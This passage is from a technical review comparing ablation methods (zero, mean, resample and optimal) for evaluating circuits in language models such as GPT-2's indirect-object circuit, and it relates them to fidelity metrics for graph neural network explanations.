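$M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x; v)$ is its output when the part is fixed at the value $v$, and $\ell$ measures the difference between them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the last type, which uses the constant that changes the model's output least on average.

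Zero may look like a natural way to switch a part off, but later layers may rely on the part's average output as a constant, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out. Suppose a part outputs 4 or 6 with equal probability, so its output averages 5 and varies by 1. A later layer has learned to subtract 5, which leaves −1 or +1. The table shows what happens to that result under each type of ablation:

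| Ablation | Result in the later layer | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | 26 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | −1 or +1, at random | 2 |
| Optimal | 0 | 1 |

Under zero ablation, the result changes by −4 or −6, so the average squared change is (16 + 36)/2 = 26. Of this, 25 comes from the missing constant and 1 from the information that distinguished one input from another. The part would look very important even if no later layer used that information.

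Mean ablation solves the problem here, but not always. Suppose the later layer uses only the distance of the part's output from 5. Both real outputs, 4 and 6, give a distance of 1, so the later layer gets no information about the input from the part. Mean ablation sets the output to 5, which makes the distance 0, a value that never occurs in normal operation. Resampling leaves the distance at 1, and so does optimal ablation, which would set the output to 4 or 6.

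### Deleting words from the input

The closest parallel to deleting bonds is deleting words from a text, which changes the model's input rather than its internal states. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) studies two metrics for text classifiers, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which are Fidelity− and Fidelity+ with words in place of bonds.

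Hase and colleagues accept that when replacing words lowers a single trained model's confidence, the replacement caused the drop. They object that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. They imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the experimenter replaces the word with a special mask token that never appeared in this training. The model's output for that token depends largely on its earlier settings and random initial weights, yet it affects every explanation. This argument differs from the one about being true to the model or to the data because it concerns what people take the score to mean.

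To find out how much the method of removal matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification datasets. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens in five ways and measured accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the removed tokens. Replacing a token's vector with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask token.

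Filling the gaps with words to which a language model assigned high probability was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it is the most realistic replacement. Accuracy may be a misleading measure here, since a fluent new word can change a sentence's meaning and therefore its correct label.

Their remedy was to train the classifier on masked text from the start. Each training batch contained a second copy of every text with only 5 to 50 percent of its tokens left. Accuracy on intact text fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on masked text improved by up to 22.9 points. The explanation scores also changed. These are the sufficiency scores, in percentage points, on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Lower is better:

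| Explainer | Standard training | Training with masked text |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 |

LIME fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and Anchors searches for words that almost always preserve it. Anchors did better than LIME on the standard classifiers and worse on the others. Random search, which tries many random selections and keeps the best-scoring one, did best of the four in both columns. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make the metrics easier to optimize, because it is easier to find a selection that pushes the classifier's confidence to an extreme.

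This approach explains and scores the same model, whereas F-Fidelity scores a fine-tuned copy that might differ from the original. However, the method has to be part of the model's training and can't be applied to a finished model without changing it.

### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

Wang and colleagues found a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. Given "After Anna and Paul had lunch, Paul passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Anna". The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. It finds the names, suppresses the one that occurs twice, and then copies the other to the output.

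They tested it with mean ablation because zero ablation had given noisy results. They took the averages from sentences with the same structure but three different names. This removes what varies between sentences, such as which name a head copies, and keeps what stays the same, such as the fact that it copies a name. Averages over the original sentences would also have kept the information that one name occurs twice.

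The full model gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name's, on average. Running only the circuit changed this difference by 0.46, so Wang and colleagues report that the circuit achieves 87 percent of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit, which left out the heads that work against the correct name and a group of backup heads, changed the difference by only 0.1. It had a better faithfulness score even though it was a less complete account of the model.

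The researchers found the backup heads when they ablated all three heads that normally copy the name. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. This is the same problem as with the second nitro group, except that some of the backups do little until the main heads are ablated. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model developed backups because it was trained with dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. If they are right, fine-tuning a GNN on randomly masked graphs could create backups in the same way.

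To find missing parts, they removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$ and compared the results. With $F$ as the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

The score was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads with the same function. But a search that added heads to $K$ one at a time found sets with scores as high as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore matches the model in normal operation but can differ greatly from it when certain heads are missing.

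*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) shows that a better replacement value doesn't solve the backup problem, and that ablating heads jointly matters more. The paper tries to identify the backup heads in this circuit. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC between 0.603 (zero ablation) and 0.753 (mean ablation), where 0.5 is guessing. A ranking that accounts for the ablation of other heads reached 0.941 to 0.974 with all four replacement values tested.

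### Resampling according to a hypothesis

A circuit identifies which parts of a model matter, but researchers usually also have a theory about what each part computes. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method for testing such theories. The method replaces every internal value with the value from another input, chosen at random from those that should give an equivalent value if the theory is true. It does this throughout the model at once, working back from the output.

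Suppose the theory is that one part of the model checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. The part's value for the list (5, 6, 7) can then be swapped with its value for (8, 0, 4), because both lists pass the check. If a part is unimportant under the theory, its value can come from any input. If the theory is correct, these swaps should leave the model's performance unchanged.

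Redwood Research prefers resampling because a part can be unimportant even if the model needs its output to lie in the usual range. "Unimportant" here means only that the output doesn't have to match the current input. Resampling breaks that match but keeps the output in its usual range, while zero and mean ablation also remove the output's normal variation.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. One version of the theory recovered 88 percent of the model's performance and another recovered 84 percent, but the most detailed version, which combined the two, recovered only 72 percent. For a second model, a standard account of how it continues repeated sequences recovered only 35 percent. After the researchers allowed information to flow along more paths, the figure rose to 86 percent.

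They take the 72 percent as a sign that the theory is subtly wrong. The score may also be low because the detailed version combines values from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Each value is real, but no single input would produce them all together, much as a mixed graph can contain two real fragments that don't fit together. A high score isn't conclusive either. If two values normally vary together, drawing them independently makes their sum less variable, which can improve performance and make a wrong theory look better.

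A co-author later wrote that he no longer knew how to interpret the numbers the method produces. In another comment, the team credited the work with negative results about interpretability that led the group to leave the field a few months later.

### Scores that depend on the procedure

Researchers can also run an ablation in reverse, using activation patching. They run the model on a normal prompt and save its internal values, then run it on a corrupted prompt and restore one saved value to see how much of the original answer returns. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to corrupt the prompt. One adds strong random noise to the vectors of the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as one landmark with another.

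They looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts. Adding noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers. Replacing words produced a peak two to five times lower, although both methods are supposed to locate the same process.

Zhang and Nanda found some direct evidence in the indirect-object circuit that noise disrupts the model. The heads that copy the name normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they split it between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer this attention brought back the full logit difference when words were replaced (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but only 0.49 with noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend replacing words where possible, because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence.

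They also advise against measuring the effect as a probability. When a corrupted prompt has reduced the correct answer's probability to 0.03, a head that suppresses that answer can lower the probability by at most another 0.03, so the head is easy to miss. The difference between two logits has no lower limit. Di Mauro and colleagues found that the choice between logits and probabilities could also change results for GNNs.

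Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices in the design of an ablation, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to treat token positions separately. They listed seven well-known studies, and no two had made all the same choices. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit using the measure that had given 87 percent:

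$$\text{Logit difference recovered} = \frac{\text{average logit difference with only the circuit}}{\text{average logit difference of the full model}} \times 100\%$$

Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position gave lower scores than ablating only those outside the circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised scores considerably. The version closest to what the circuit's discoverers proposed, which used edges and specific positions, had a median score well above 100 percent, and some other versions fell below 0.

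A circuit's score even depends on whether we average over prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 500 percent, which average 288 percent. Miller and colleagues found a large increase of this kind in real data, where a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100 percent can therefore come from prompts with large errors in both directions.

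Miller and colleagues argue that some choices in an ablation study have no correct procedure. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew its algorithm. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with identical information. An earlier comparison had tested search methods based on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and none had fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the resampling circuit instead, and ablated edges throughout, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

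For the indirect-object task, a researcher should use zero ablation to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, but can use mean ablation to study only how the model chooses between names. The replacement value therefore helps define what the experiment tests, as does the choice between deleting a bond and suppressing its message in a GNN.

### Separating missing information from misleading information

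Li and Janson split the effect of an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the ablated part carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or can conflict with other parts so badly that later states become incoherent. Fidelity+ can be split similarly into lost information and the network's error on the masked graph.

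If a replacement value doesn't depend on the input, it deletes everything the part knew. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all meet this condition, so they delete equally much. Li and Janson prove that the optimal constant causes the smallest loss any such method can achieve. Writing $\Delta$ for the loss that an ablation causes:

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{opt}} + (\Delta - \Delta_{\text{opt}})$$

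The second term must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant lowers the loss without giving the model any more information. In the worked example, zero ablation's 26 splits into a first term of 1 and a second term of 25. The first term can still include some spoofing, since every constant may mislead the model a little.

They measured these losses for individual heads and MLPs on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the optimal loss was 11.1 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that from resampling and 33.0 percent of that from mean ablation. Most of the loss that the older methods measured for a typical component was therefore due to spoofing. Resampling did worse than mean ablation, even though its values all come from real sentences, because a value from another sentence can point to the wrong name.

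For whole circuits with 1,000 edges, the best had 62 percent less loss under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88 percent less than under resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand also compared better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had 29 percent less loss than the handmade one, while under the other methods, automated searches found smaller circuits with about 85 percent less loss. Li and Janson consider the handmade circuit a thorough account of the mechanism, so they take this as evidence that the older scores were too harsh.

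However, a low loss doesn't show that the model is in a normal state, because the search can settle on a constant that no real input produces, as long as the output stays close to the original. When the search fits hundreds of constants together for a circuit, the constants can also supply useful defaults, such as a general tendency to output a name, so the score reflects both the circuit and its fitted constants.

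*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026) tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which makes such defaults less helpful. On the indirect-object task, agreement on errors was only 14.2 percent. Adding 63 combinations of heads and token positions raised it to 75.1 percent. The original circuit had evidently left out much of what produces the errors, which a score averaged over mostly correct answers wouldn't reveal.

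### Interventions that activate hidden pathways

Using real values doesn't guarantee a realistic state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's normal states fill a disc of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. But taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes, where the numbers can vary independently. They also measured three common types of intervention on real models, and all three moved the internal states away from their normal distribution.

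Some of these shifts are harmless, for example if later layers ignore the direction of the change. Others activate hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns a state to class A if its score is above zero. To turn class B states into class A states, they added the average difference between the two classes. This raised one B state's score from 0 to 0.5, which changed its class to A as intended. The result seems to confirm that the network uses the added direction to represent class A, but the whole 0.5 came from a hidden unit that is never active for natural states of either class.

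A strange state can therefore preserve, produce or disrupt the expected output. Similarly, an explanation could get a good Fidelity− score for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues also show that the same intervention can look harmless in one context and change the prediction in another, so a test on a limited set of prompts can miss the effect.

Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy for methods that learn which directions to swap. It adds a penalty for moving away from natural states that have the intended properties. In an artificial task, the distance from the natural distribution fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the swaps still produced the intended answer more than 99 percent of the time. They acknowledge that smaller shifts don't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

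### Practice in 2026

Researchers haven't settled on one type of ablation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), from January, uses mean ablation and puts both tests on a common scale. With $m$ as the average of the output measure and $\varnothing$ as the model with every part ablated:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad\qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

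A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and a completeness of 0 because nothing useful remains without it. The ordinary fidelity formulas don't subtract the output for an empty graph, so a good Fidelity− can come partly from the network predicting its default class.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026) measures necessity with zero ablation, but acknowledges that zero is arbitrary and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) resamples the edges outside each circuit. It compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all 100. This is the same check as comparing an explainer with randomly chosen bonds, though it may be easier to pass, because a small random set of edges may not connect the input to the output.

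In October, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) went further and made the choice of ablation part of the result. It measures the effect of a fixed set of heads under removal and under patching in two directions, and reports how much the effect depends on the replacement. This matches Di Mauro and colleagues' advice for GNNs.

### How the two fields correspond

| Graph explanations | Language model circuits | Shared difficulty |
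|---|---|---|
| Keep only S (Fidelity−) | Run only the circuit | The experimenter replaces most of the graph or model at once |
| Delete S (Fidelity+) | Ablate the circuit | Backups can hide the effect |
| Delete edges | Zero ablation | Later layers lose a signal they expect |
| Replace the complement | Resample ablation | Real pieces may not fit together, or may suggest another answer |
| Renormalized edge weights in GCN and GAT | Attention and layer normalization | Removing one part changes the influence of others |

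The last row needs explanation. Attention in a transformer uses a softmax, as in a GAT, so blocking one token gives the others more weight. Layer normalization rescales a token's state to a standard size before the next part of the model uses it. Suppose a simplified version only sets the state's length to 1, and the state is the sum of two perpendicular contributions with lengths 3 and 4. Their combined length is 5, so rescaling shrinks them to 0.6 and 0.8. If an experimenter zeroes the second, the first has length 1 after rescaling instead of 0.6, although the contribution itself has not changed. The surviving messages in a GCN grow in a similar way under structural deletion.

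Unlike graph masks, which change the input, ablations change a model's internal states and leave the sentence intact. Data on real molecules can, in principle, separate lost information from the network's error, but there is no comparable fact about the world for an attention head set to zero. This makes the case for intervening without regard to realism somewhat stronger for circuits, since the question is about the model's mechanism from the start. But the parts of a model all compute their values from the same sentence, so changing one part alone will often create a combination of values that no sentence produces.

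Molecules also have explicit rules of validity that software can check. Internal states have no such rules, so researchers can only measure how far a state lies from those the model normally produces. This distance can be misleading because a large shift may be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, while a small one can activate a hidden pathway. However, realistic replacements are easier to make for some language tasks than for molecules. Swapping the names in a sentence leaves the grammar intact, whereas swapping a nitro group for another group can change the bonding and chemistry of the whole molecule. Li and Janson point out that suitable swaps are hard to design for less regular tasks.

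Retraining is also much less practical for language models. GInX-Eval's repeated training is feasible for a small GNN, but retraining a large language model for each explanation would take far too much compute, and an automated circuit search may test thousands of edges one at a time. Retraining could also create new backups or move the computation to other heads, so the circuit being tested might no longer exist. Optimal ablation avoids retraining by fitting only the replacement values and leaving the model's weights unchanged.
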